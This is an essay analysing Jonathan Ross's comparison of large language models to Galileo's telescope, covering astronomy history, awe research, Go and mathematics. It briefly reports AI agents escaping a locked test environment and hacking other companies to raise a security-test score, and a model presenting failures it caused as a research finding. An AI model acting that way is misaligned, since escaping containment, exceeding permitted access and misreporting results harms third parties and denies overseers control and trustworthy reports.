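# Jonathan Ross's comparison of large language models to Galileo's telescope

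## What Ross said, where and when

Jonathan Ross is an engineer who started the chip project at Google that became the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and later founded the chip company Groq. When people ask him whether they should be afraid of artificial intelligence, he compares large language models to Galileo's telescope. The telescope showed that the universe was much larger than people had believed, which made them feel small, and in time they came to find it beautiful. Ross thinks large language models are doing the same for intelligence, and he expects people to stop being afraid. He has made the comparison in public at least three times: on a stage in Paris in spring 2024, in a social media thread that November, and on a podcast in September 2025.

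### Ross and his work

Ross dropped out of high school, found a job as a programmer and attended classes at Hunter College without enrolling. He transferred to New York University, took doctoral courses there as an undergraduate, and left without a degree. At Google he built test systems for advertising and worked with the speech team in the evenings. Ross said in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, the transcript of the Paris event, that the team had trained a model that transcribed speech better than people could, but that Google could not afford the 20 to 40 billion dollars of new data centres needed to put it into service. He started the TPU as a side project, paid for with a vice president's leftover budget, to speed up matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that took up most of Google's processor time. The World Economic Forum's *Jonathan Ross*, a short biography, credits him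 with designing and implementing the core elements of the first TPU.

His last task on the TPU was moving AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of Google's DeepMind laboratory, onto the new chips. By his account, AlphaGo running on 48 TPUs won 99 of 100 games against the same software running on 170 graphics processors (GPUs). He concluded that more computing power improved play, and that running models would become a problem of scale. After working at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects, he founded Groq in 2016. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, licensed Groq's technology in late 2025, and Ross moved to Nvidia as its chief software architect. *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026), an interview with the podcaster David Senra, values the deal at $20 billion. Ross said there that the money arrived about three weeks after the call in which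 someone first suggested the deal.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models*, a World Economic Forum panel at Davos in 2024, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, said that engineers remove words from a text and train a large neural network to fill them in. For systems like ChatGPT, he said, the missing word is the last one. Inference means running a trained model to get answers. According to Fortune (2024), Nvidia's GPUs handled both training and inference, while Groq built its chips for inference alone. Compute is the computing capacity that training and inference use. Groq sold compute for inference, so Ross had a commercial stake in the technology he was telling people not to fear.

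### The documented uses

The earliest known version is also the fullest. Ross gave it at the end of an on-stage conversation with Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the investment firm Social Capital and an early investor in Groq. LongPort's *Groq CEO's latest interview* (2024), dated 18 April, places the conversation at the RAISE Summit, an AI conference in Paris. DailyCoin's *R.AI.SE Summit 2024* (2024), a press release published in February, announced a one-day event on 8 April at the Westin Paris Vendôme, and Dataconomy's *RAISE Summit 2025 brings AI heavyweights to Paris* (2025) lists Palihapitiya among the 2024 keynote speakers. The press release does not mention Ross, so 8 April is an inference, but two remarks made on stage fit it well. Ross said Groq had 75,000 developers slightly more than 30 days after opening its developer console, and Palihapitiya said Nvidia had announced its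 B200 chip a few weeks earlier.

Most of the conversation was about chips, costs and the competition with Nvidia. For his last question, Palihapitiya said that everybody was worried about what AI means, and he asked for Ross's views on the future of AI, on jobs and on "all of this typical stuff that people worry about". Ross left jobs aside. He said people often ask him whether we should be afraid of AI, and he answered by talking about Galileo. Ross said Galileo got into trouble because he invented the telescope (in fact, he didn't invent it), popularized it, and claimed that people were much smaller than everyone wanted to believe. People were supposed to be the center of the universe, Ross said, and as the telescope improved, it became more obvious that they weren't.

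Ross then said that "large language models are the telescope for the mind". He said it has become clear that "intelligence is larger than we are", which makes people feel very small and is scary. But people got used to the larger universe, he said, and started to see how beautiful it was and where they fit in it. He thought the same would happen with intelligence. People will realize that it is more vast than they ever imagined and understand their place in it, and "we're not gonna be afraid of it".

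Palihapitiya, who had asked the question, called this a beautiful way to end, and the session closed to applause. He was an investor in Groq, and the session had mostly presented the company's advantages to developers and founders, so it is not surprising that he did not press the point. As a result, Ross never had to explain in Paris what "larger" means when applied to intelligence, or why people's feelings about astronomy should guide their feelings about AI.

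The English text of the Paris talk is a machine transcript. A time-stamped copy of *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* is labelled "Whisper Transcript", after OpenAI's speech-recognition program. It has "Grok" for Groq throughout, and "drug" in a last remark after the applause, but the telescope passage has no obvious errors of this kind. LongPort published an AI translation of the conversation with the same steps in the same order, but it has "telescopes of thought" and can't be used to check the exact words.

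The second use is in a thread of five posts that Ross began on the social network Bluesky on 28 November 2024. The first post opens with a question he says he gets asked a lot, "Should I be afraid of AI?" It then introduces "this guy who got in a lot of trouble once", Galileo, and stops there. A public mirror of his feed has this post but not the other four. The opening is so close to the Paris answer that the rest probably followed it too, but how the thread ended is undocumented. Ross began at least five threads between 26 November and 8 January. The other four were about Groq's output target, the scaling of language models, the difficulty of selling new chips, and the tendency of cheaper compute to raise demand for it.

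The third use comes from an interview with Harry Stebbings, the host of the venture capital podcast 20VC. The episode page, 20VC's *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025), dates it 29 September. Ross told Stebbings that over time people would realize that "LLMs are the telescope of the mind". He said that the models make people feel really small right now, but that in a hundred years people will see that intelligence is more vast than they could have imagined, "and we're going to think that's beautiful".

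These sentences come from a list of key quotes in a machine-made summary of the 20VC episode. The summary omits the question that prompted them and the surrounding conversation. The podcast's agenda lists a closing quick-fire round, starting at 1:16:53, that covers Ross's biggest fear. He may have made the remark there, but the agenda does not mention a telescope anywhere. The quotations may also be inexact, since the same list renders CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as "Coulda".

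There is no known use of the comparison from 2026. Ross gave at least three interviews that year after his move to Nvidia. The published outlines of two of them, *An endless demand for compute* (2026) with Julia Turc in June and the Senra interview in July, list topics including chips, the Nvidia deal and leadership, but not whether people should fear AI. *The Inference Revolution* (2026), a 15-minute session at the Sohn Investment Conference in May, is a likelier place for a fourth use. Its list of questions includes "Do you want to talk about sentience?" at 13:36, but the openly published part of the transcript ends at 5:34. In that part, Ross makes a different space comparison, saying that training and inference are separate problems, much as getting to the moon and landing on it were.

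Ross may well have made this comparison many more times than the three documented over about eighteen months, since in both 2024 versions he says he hears the question about fear a lot.

### How the wording changed

| | Paris, April 2024 | Bluesky, November 2024 | 20VC, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for his views on AI, jobs and people's worries | "Should I be afraid of AI?" | Unknown |
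| Galileo | Named, with his troubles | Named, with his troubles | Absent from the quoted sentences |
| Key phrase | "telescope for the mind" | Missing | "telescope of the mind" |
| When people's feelings will change | No date | Missing | In a hundred years |
| Ending | People are no longer afraid | Missing | People find it beautiful |
| Kind of text | Machine transcript | Ross's own post, first of five | Quotation in a machine-made summary |

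The change from "for" to "of" is too small to support a conclusion. The speech recognition got "CUDA" wrong and could have gotten the preposition wrong too. In both versions, the model is the instrument and intelligence is what people see through it.

The more important difference is the hundred-year time frame Ross gave on the 2025 podcast. In Paris he gave no date, so his listeners could take the "we" who will stop being afraid to mean themselves. Hardly any adult who heard the podcast will be alive in a century to find out whether he was right. The 2025 version is therefore a more cautious forecast, and less comforting to someone who is frightened now.

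The Paris answer ends on fear, where the question started, while the podcast quotation ends on beauty and does not mention fear. The significance of this difference is unclear, because the podcast quotation comes from a list of key quotes and may leave out what Ross said next.

The two versions also differ in what Ross treats as settled. In Paris he said it had already become clear that intelligence is larger than we are, and that only its full extent remained for people to discover. On the podcast he said people would recognize only later that language models are a telescope. In both versions he describes people as already feeling small.

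### The argument laid out

Together, the Paris and podcast versions form a two-step argument. Ross does not number his premises, and he only implies the sixth one below.

The first step concerns what language models show:

1. People once believed that they were at the center of the universe.
2. The telescope showed that they were not, and the better it got, the more obvious it became that they were small.
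3. Language models do for intelligence what the telescope did for the universe.
4. So language models show that intelligence is larger than human intelligence, and this makes people feel small and scares them.

The second step is a prediction about how people will come to feel:

5. Over time people got used to the larger universe, found it beautiful and understood their place in it.
6. People will react to the size of intelligence as they reacted to the size of the universe.
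7. So people will get used to the size of intelligence, find it beautiful, understand their place in it and stop being afraid.

The last line combines the two versions. The outright statement that people will stop being afraid comes from the Paris version, while Ross says outright on the podcast that they will find the vastness of intelligence beautiful. In Paris he speaks of the beauty of the universe and implies the same about intelligence by adding that he thinks the same thing is going to happen.

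Someone could accept the first step and reject the second, agreeing that language models have shown human intelligence to be a small part of what is possible but becoming more worried as a result. When people ask Ross whether they should be afraid, he tells them that one day they won't be, which doesn't directly answer the question.

In Paris, Ross talks mostly about the historical premises, with several sentences on Galileo and on how people came to terms with a larger universe. In each version, he takes one sentence to claim that language models do for intelligence what the telescope did for the universe, and he doesn't support the claim with an example of something a model has done.

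## Language models as an instrument that shows how large intelligence is

Ross gets several historical facts wrong, but he is right that better telescopes kept enlarging the known universe, which is the part of the history his argument needs. The first step of his argument is weaker where it applies this lesson to intelligence.

### Galileo, the telescope and the trial

The telescope came from the Netherlands. In October 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker in Middelburg, asked the Dutch government for a patent on a tube with lenses that made distant things look closer. The government turned him down, partly because other people knew how to make the same device. Galileo, then a professor of mathematics at Padua, heard about it in 1609 and worked out how to build his own. The Dutch instrument magnified about three times. By the end of the year Galileo was observing the sky with one that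 magnified about twenty times.

In March 1610, Galileo published his observations in a short book, *Sidereus Nuncius* ("The Starry Messenger"). He described mountains on the Moon and four moons circling Jupiter. Astronomers had long recognized nine stars in Orion's belt and sword, and Galileo drew eighty more. He also drew 36 stars around the six Pleiades that most people can see. He found that the Milky Way was a mass of stars too numerous to count.

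Ross says Galileo got into trouble for claiming that people were small, but the Church's dispute with him was about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. In February 1616, theologians advising the Roman Inquisition judged the claims that the Sun stands still at the center of the world and that the Earth moves to be foolish and absurd in philosophy. They also judged the first claim heretical and the second at least an error of faith. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine told Galileo to give up these views, and the Church suspended Copernicus's book until censors had corrected it. Galileo returned to the subject in his *Dialogue* of 1632. The next year the Inquisition tried him, found him "vehemently suspected of heresy" for holding that the Earth moves around a stationary Sun, and made him renounce the view. He spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

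This argument was older than the telescope, since Copernicus had published his theory in 1543, and Galileo's observations didn't settle it. The phases of Venus, which he saw later in 1610, showed that Venus circles the Sun, but they fitted Tycho Brahe's system as well as Copernicus's. In the system of Brahe, a Danish astronomer, the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

Ross also assumes that losing the center was a humiliation. Dennis Danielson, a historian of ideas at the University of British Columbia, has argued against this for more than twenty years. In *The Great Copernican Cliché*, a lecture to American astronomers, Danielson (2001) objected to equating an Earth-centered universe with a human-centered one. In the older physics, the heavens were perfect and the center was the bottom, where heavy and corruptible matter collected. In *busting myths in a universe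 of earths*, he quotes the Renaissance scholar Giovanni Pico, who called this region the "excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Copernicus raised the Earth's status by making it a planet like Venus and Jupiter.

In a passage from a 2009 book chapter, reprinted as *Dennis R. Danielson on Heliocentrism as a Promotion*, Danielson writes that it seemed scandalous at the time to promote humankind in this way and to put the Sun, which people associated with God, in the tainted central spot. Copernicus and his followers therefore tried to improve the center's reputation. Galileo also raised the Earth's status in *Sidereus Nuncius*, the book that made the telescope famous, where he promised to prove that the Earth was not the place where the universe's filth collects.

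Danielson's argument undermines Ross's claim about the center, but Ross could still keep his claim about size. Danielson accepts that people became more aware of how tiny the Earth is as astronomers learned how vast the universe is. He denies only that being small makes people insignificant, and he cites Johannes Kepler, who asked in the early 1600s who would accept a body as wide as the universe in exchange for having no soul.

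### How far the universe grew

In Galileo's day nobody knew how far away the stars were. Astronomers knew that as the Earth goes around the Sun, a nearby star should seem to shift slightly against more distant ones, an effect called parallax. They could find the star's distance by measuring that shift, but nobody could detect one. Danielson notes that Jesuit astronomers such as Giovanni Battista Riccioli used this as an argument against Copernicus. They reasoned that if the stars were far enough away to show no parallax, each star had to be wider than the Earth's whole orbit, which seemed preposterous.

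In 1838, Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of a star, 61 Cygni, as about 0.314 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). A star with a parallax of *p* seconds is 206,265/*p* times as far from us as the Sun is, so 61 Cygni was about 657,000 times as far away as the Sun. Light takes a little over ten years to travel that distance.

By 1920 astronomers were arguing about whether anything existed outside the Milky Way. The Planetary Society's *On Cosmic Discovery and Human Significance* recounts that Harlow Shapley had calculated that the Sun was 65,000 light-years from the Milky Way's center. He thought the spiral nebulae, faint whirls of light, were nearby objects inside the Milky Way. Heber Curtis argued against him in a pair of lectures that year.

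Edwin Hubble settled the question with the 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson in California. In 1923 he found a Cepheid in the Andromeda nebula. Cepheids are stars that brighten and dim in a regular cycle, and the length of the cycle gives their true brightness. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so a Cepheid that looks 10,000 times fainter than an identical one is 100 times as far away. Hubble calculated that Andromeda was about 930,000 light-years away, far enough to be a separate galaxy. (Astronomers now put it at about 2.5 million.) If 61 Cygni were one meter away, Andromeda would be about 90 kilometers away by Hubble's figure.

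Ross is right, then, that people looked smaller as telescopes improved. Bessel and Hubble also both measured distance, so "larger" has a clear meaning for the universe. Intelligence has no unit like the light-year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index, but the ranking of models changes with the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If two models can't be ranked in a single order, it is even harder to say how much larger intelligence is than people.

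### What people see through a language model

A telescope lets people see things that would exist without it, such as Andromeda. When a language model does something impressive, though, people are observing an ability of the model itself, which engineers built from text that people wrote.

Ross may mean that language models reveal a range of possible minds, of which human minds are a small part. The comparison then fits well, because that range would have been just as wide if nobody had built a computer, as the universe was just as large before anyone built a telescope. Or he may mean only that language models are themselves smarter than people. The comparison would then fit less well, because the models would be a new, larger intelligence rather than an instrument for seeing something that already existed.

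Ross's words support the reading that the telescope shows the range of possible minds. In *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, he compares the models to the telescope itself and expects people to understand "our place in it". That phrase makes more sense if "it" is a range of minds that includes ours than if "it" is a model. His work on AlphaGo may have pushed him toward this view, since the program's gains from extra computing power gave no sign that human skill was the upper limit.

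However, a language model can reveal that range only by being an example of it. A telescope on Earth can show that Andromeda is two million light-years away, but a language model has to do something no person has done to show that a mind could do it.

If models only repeat what people have written, they don't pass this test. They would show that humanity knows more than any one person does, which is much less surprising than the discovery Ross describes. Someone could still feel small next to such a model because of the amount of text used to train it, even though all of that text came from sources that people had assembled. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, estimate that a person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to read the 13 trillion words used to train a leading model of early 2024.

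### Whether a model could make Galileo's leap

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, think language models more or less repeat their training text. They describe a model as learning which words tend to go together and then producing likely sequences of words. This makes it very good at rephrasing, but they argue that it can judge whether a statement is true only by how often the statement appears in its training text.

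Their main example also involves Galileo. It imagines a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written up to then. Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbooks put the Earth at the center, and the few Copernican works would have little effect on the model. Asked about Galileo, it would call his view delusional. It would be more likely to endorse Brahe's published claims about astrology, because it could not tell a widely held false belief from a true one that few people held. A post on the Vatican Observatory's blog notes that this imagined verdict is close to the real one of 1616.

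Felin and Holweg contrast this with how people learn. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or about 36.5 million in five years, and goes on to say things that this input can't account for. People also form theories that go against the available data and then look for new data to test them, as the Wright brothers did when they broke flight down into lift, propulsion and steering. As evidence about the models of the time, Felin and Holweg cite work in which small changes to the wording of well-known reasoning puzzles lowered the models' performance to well below human level. Their argument is about AI up to 2024, and they acknowledge in a footnote that future systems might reason as people do.

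Ross partly agreed with them. In August 2025 he told a Yahoo Finance podcast that models would make fewer and fewer mistakes, but that picking the most obvious answer doesn't produce good science or an unknown drug. OODA Loop's *Nvidia rival Groq makes a bold prediction on what’s next for AI* quotes him as saying "Invention is next" and reports that he thought it likely within his lifetime. This fits poorly with the telescope comparison. If models couldn't yet discover anything, it is hard to see what had made it clear by the time he spoke in Paris, sixteen months earlier, that intelligence is larger than we are.

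Language models soon began to invent, at least in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers thin out irregularly as numbers get larger, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. The estimate is off by about 130, and the hypothesis allows an error of about 550. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove that the limit always holds.

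Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. Williams also describes progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had released a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann announcement.

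These results refute the claim that language models can't produce new knowledge. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model could not have found one by repeating what it had read most often. Lean also gives models the access to truth that Felin and Holweg said they lack, because it rejects invalid steps no matter how many people have written them down.

The results don't quite match the 1633 example, though. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude didn't have to contradict accepted opinion as Galileo did. It also had help. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Felin and Holweg think that posing a problem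 is a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and a person had posed this problem 167 years earlier.

The Riemann proof is still the best evidence for Ross's first step, but it also shows a weakness in his comparison. Nobody can take in the proof the way anyone with a good enough telescope could see Jupiter's moons. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". People now know that the hypothesis is true but not why, perhaps because the reasons are beyond human minds, or perhaps because the proof is badly organized and a much shorter one exists.

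### Where people are still ahead

In the same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, which is close to what Felin and Holweg would have predicted.

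An earlier round in October shows what such failures look like. Each model got about the same information as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt at each of 11 tasks with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Working out whether a strange result comes from the world or from the instrument is a basic part of science, and Galileo's critics raised that question about his telescope.

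Differences in feedback may partly explain the gap between the two kinds of result. A model gets constant, reliable feedback in mathematics, but no signal that an experiment is badly designed. Feedback can't be the full explanation, because people also remain ahead at Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game with clear rules and a clear outcome. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model won 20% of its runs at the hardest level, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

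Epoch's test was small, and the models worked alone, whereas an expert mathematician guided Claude. Even so, the test limits what Ross can claim. The mathematical results show that intelligence extends beyond people in at least one direction, but not that today's models are ahead of people in general. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this unevenness "jagged", saying that Anthropic's newest model often works at an expert's level but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps are closing, however. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

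## From feeling small to losing the fear

In the second step of his argument, Ross predicts that people will get used to the size of intelligence, as they got used to the size of the universe, and will stop being afraid. Nobody can check this yet, since it may take a century to come true. But psychologists have studied how people react to vast things, and professional Go players and mathematicians have already seen AI do what they are best at.

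### What feeling small does to people

Psychologists would call the emotion Ross describes awe. Keltner and Haidt (2003), in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, identify two perceptions that all clear cases of awe share: something is vast, and it doesn't fit the person's existing picture of the world, so the picture has to change. Five other perceptions make awe more or less pleasant: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Ross's story fits this definition well. People meet an intelligence larger than their own, their old picture of themselves fails, and what first seemed threatening comes to seem beautiful. But the definition doesn't imply that threat turns into beauty with time.

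Experiments do support Ross on one point, that feeling small need not be unpleasant. *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (Piff, Dietze and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies with 2,078 people. In one, 254 students watched a five-minute video of sweeping landscapes from the BBC series Planet Earth, a comic montage of animals, or a man describing how to build a kitchen countertop. The students then rated four statements, such as "I feel small or insignificant", from 1 to 7. The landscape group averaged 4.72, the animal group 3.65 and the countertop group 3.01. Each student also got 10 points, which counted as entries in a raffle, and could give some of them to a stranger. The landscape group gave away 5.21 points on average, compared with 4.50 in the animal group and 4.31 in the countertop group. In a pilot test, the landscapes left people about as happy as the funny animals did.

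The effect also appeared outdoors. Ninety students spent one minute looking up at either a grove of eucalyptus trees more than 200 feet tall or an ordinary campus building, and then an experimenter dropped a box of 11 pens, pretending it was an accident. The students who had looked at the trees picked up slightly more pens on average (7.70 against 7.02). They also thought they deserved less money for taking part ($3.57 against $5.74).

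Feeling small is different from feeling insignificant, and in *Small but still significant*, Edwards, Mendenhall and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They showed 228 students either the Northern Lights or a reel of news bloopers. Before and after, the students adjusted the size of a figure representing themselves and a circle representing their surroundings. Those who saw the Northern Lights made the figure smaller and the circle larger, but they felt less insignificant afterwards than before. Across four experiments, the researchers found that awe shrinks the self without making people feel insignificant, though the shrinking isn't reliable. When 291 adults wrote about a past experience of awe, their sense of their own size didn't change. Danielson draws the same distinction about the Copernican universe, arguing that people learned that the Earth is tiny but didn't have to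 conclude that they were worthless.

### When awe comes with a threat

Most of these experiments showed people pleasant things, but the people who ask Ross about AI are frightened. In their fourth study, Piff and colleagues tested a frightening kind of awe. They showed each of 100 adults a video of tornadoes and volcanoes, colored water drops hitting milk in slow motion, or the countertop. People's sense of smallness was 4.93 after the tornadoes, 4.57 after the water drops and 3.24 after the countertop, and the difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. The tornado and water-drop groups also became more generous to a similar degree. In a pilot test, however, the tornadoes produced more fear and anxiety than the drops did, so people can feel about equally small with or without being afraid.

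Awe may make people feel more powerless when it is frightening. Takano and Nomura (2023), in *Strengthened social ties in disasters*, showed half of 486 people in Japan a picture of an aurora and the other half a picture of a tsunami, then asked them all to recall an experience of awe. The tsunami group reported more powerlessness (5.72 against 5.07 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to care for family and community. The two groups felt almost equally small.

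If frightening awe differs from pleasant awe mainly in how powerless people feel, then people could become comfortable with feeling small and still be afraid. That is a problem for Ross, who says people fear AI because it makes them feel small. The evidence is mixed. *Awe experiences associated with feelings of self-smallness lead to feeling more threatened*, a dataset from an experiment with 220 people, links smallness directly to threat, but a correlation between the two wouldn't show that either fades with time.

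There is a little evidence that familiarity can reduce fear. In *A Qualitative Study on Emotions Experienced at the Coast*, researchers interviewed people about the Belgian coast, and some described fear at the power and mystery of the sea. One man had become less scared of it through frequent contact. The researchers suggest that knowledge and familiarity could turn fearful awe into fascination, which is the change Ross predicts. But familiarity could also end the awe altogether, and people might then find AI neither frightening nor beautiful. Piff and colleagues think that whether people feel awe probably depends partly on novelty and on their getting used to it, but they leave open how the feeling develops over time.

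Piff and colleagues also offer a reason why awe doesn't seem to hurt people's self-worth. Its objects are usually not human, so people don't compare themselves with them. A language model isn't human either, but it does things that people take pride in, and those who do them for a living will find the comparison hard to avoid.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players faced that comparison in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the South Korean Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Ross had helped make the program that strong by moving it onto TPUs. According to the summary of his interview with Senra, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, he said that AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from 3,200 to 3,900. The summary attributes the rise to LPUs, the chips Groq later made, but this must be an error for TPUs. In the Elo system, a player who is *d* points ahead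 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 700-point lead therefore means winning about 98 games in 100, close to the 99 that Ross gave in Paris.

People close to the match reacted very differently. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play its move 37 in the second game about once in 10,000 times. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 a few months earlier, told Wired that the move was "so beautiful". He had been advising DeepMind since his defeat, which may have affected his view, but he reached the attitude Ross predicts in months rather than a century.

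Lee didn't reach that point. He retired in November 2019 and told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, there was an entity he could not defeat. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

Other professionals kept playing, and they got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023) used a Go program stronger than any person to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of professional moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried moves that nobody had played before more often, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

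Go offers the best historical support for Ross's second step. A machine showed that the game was larger than its best players had thought, and most of them learned from it. Chess had a similar history after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People still play and watch chess, although no human can beat the best programs.

However, the study measured moves, and players can improve at a game while enjoying it less or feeling that their skill no longer means much. Go professionals also have a protection that most workers lack. Their tournaments are between people, so no professional lost prize money to AlphaGo. If a program could have entered every tournament, far more players might have followed Lee into retirement.

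### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics has no such rule. A theorem needs only one proof, and once an AI system has found it, a person who spent years on the problem can't be the first to solve it. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of these, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Nearly all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems. The survey spread through department mailing lists and group chats, and its organizers describe it as an informal temperature check, so the figure may not hold for young mathematicians in general.

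Some written answers are close to what Ross predicts. One respondent thinks many mathematicians are grieving and will feel more positive with time. Another sees no sense in quitting mathematics just because AI is better at it, since its beauty doesn't depend on who does it. A third never did mathematics mainly for the discoveries: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

Many of the others have worries that a change of perspective wouldn't remove. They fear that somebody will use AI to solve their problem first, so some have stopped sharing unfinished work or avoid well-known conjectures. One asks what a university administrator will choose when a professor's AI use costs 2,000 and a postdoc costs 40,000 a year. Another wonders how hiring committees will recognize talent if AI can replicate a candidate's papers.

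Using AI also doesn't always make people less worried. One respondent who knows the technology well gets more done with it and spends more time on the big picture. But they expect AI to take over the big-picture work too in the next year or so, and are "much more pessimistic about the future" as a result.

Mathematicians with secure careers can more easily stay calm about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that "at this stage in my career, AI is a fantastic tool", and lists uses from proving new theorems to proofreading exams. He also thinks that mathematicians need to protect what matters in their field before AI destroys it. Seniority should make a large difference if people mainly fear losing their work, but little difference if they fear the sheer size of intelligence, because the models are equally capable whoever is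 looking at them. Career security can't explain everyone's attitude, however. The reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised that many were optimistic. Those conversations took place before the Navier–Stokes result of September.

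Wider use of AI hasn't made the general public less concerned, either. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%.

These polls don't refute Ross, who set a hundred-year horizon for his forecast on the podcast. They also can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because AI kept changing while people got used to it. The forecast has the same problem, since people who have made peace with one year's language models have to start again with the next year's, whereas Andromeda stayed the same for every generation that got used to it.

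### The stars do not act on us

The main objection to Ross's second step is that he mistakes what people are afraid of. Learning that the universe is huge changed how people saw themselves, but the distant galaxies did nothing to them. AI systems take actions, compete with people for work, and can be used to do harm. Fear of AI is therefore more than hurt pride, and it may remain even after people get used to AI.

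Integrated Threat Theory, from social psychology, separates realistic threats, which are dangers to things like people's jobs or lives, from symbolic threats, which are dangers to their values and sense of who they are. Losing the top place in intelligence is a symbolic threat, and Ross's comparison deals only with that kind. Research on public attitudes suggests that AI's ability to act also matters. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people saw AI as more harmful when it was more autonomous. Its measures didn't separate realistic from symbolic threats, so they can't show which kind people had in mind.

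Real cases support the worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of fast AI development, said afterwards that the pace might need to slow to give society time to adapt.

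A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*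 notes that they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that they disagree among themselves about much else.

If familiarity were enough to remove fear, these people should be among the least worried, because they work with the systems every day. The letter doesn't show that familiarity makes fear worse, since some signatories may have gone into AI because it already worried them. The signatories also kept building AI, but their concern was about control, and it is hard to see how finding intelligence beautiful would address that.

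Ross's best reply is that he was offering a way to think, on the scale of a century, about humans no longer being the most intelligent things around, and that he never presented it as a safety measure. A person can accept that perspective and still want a way to slow AI down. People already combine the two attitudes when they look at the sky. An asteroid probably killed off the dinosaurs, and astronomers now use telescopes to search for others that might hit the Earth, without finding the night sky any less beautiful. One of the surveyed mathematicians compared worrying about mathematics careers to a dinosaur worrying that the meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach.

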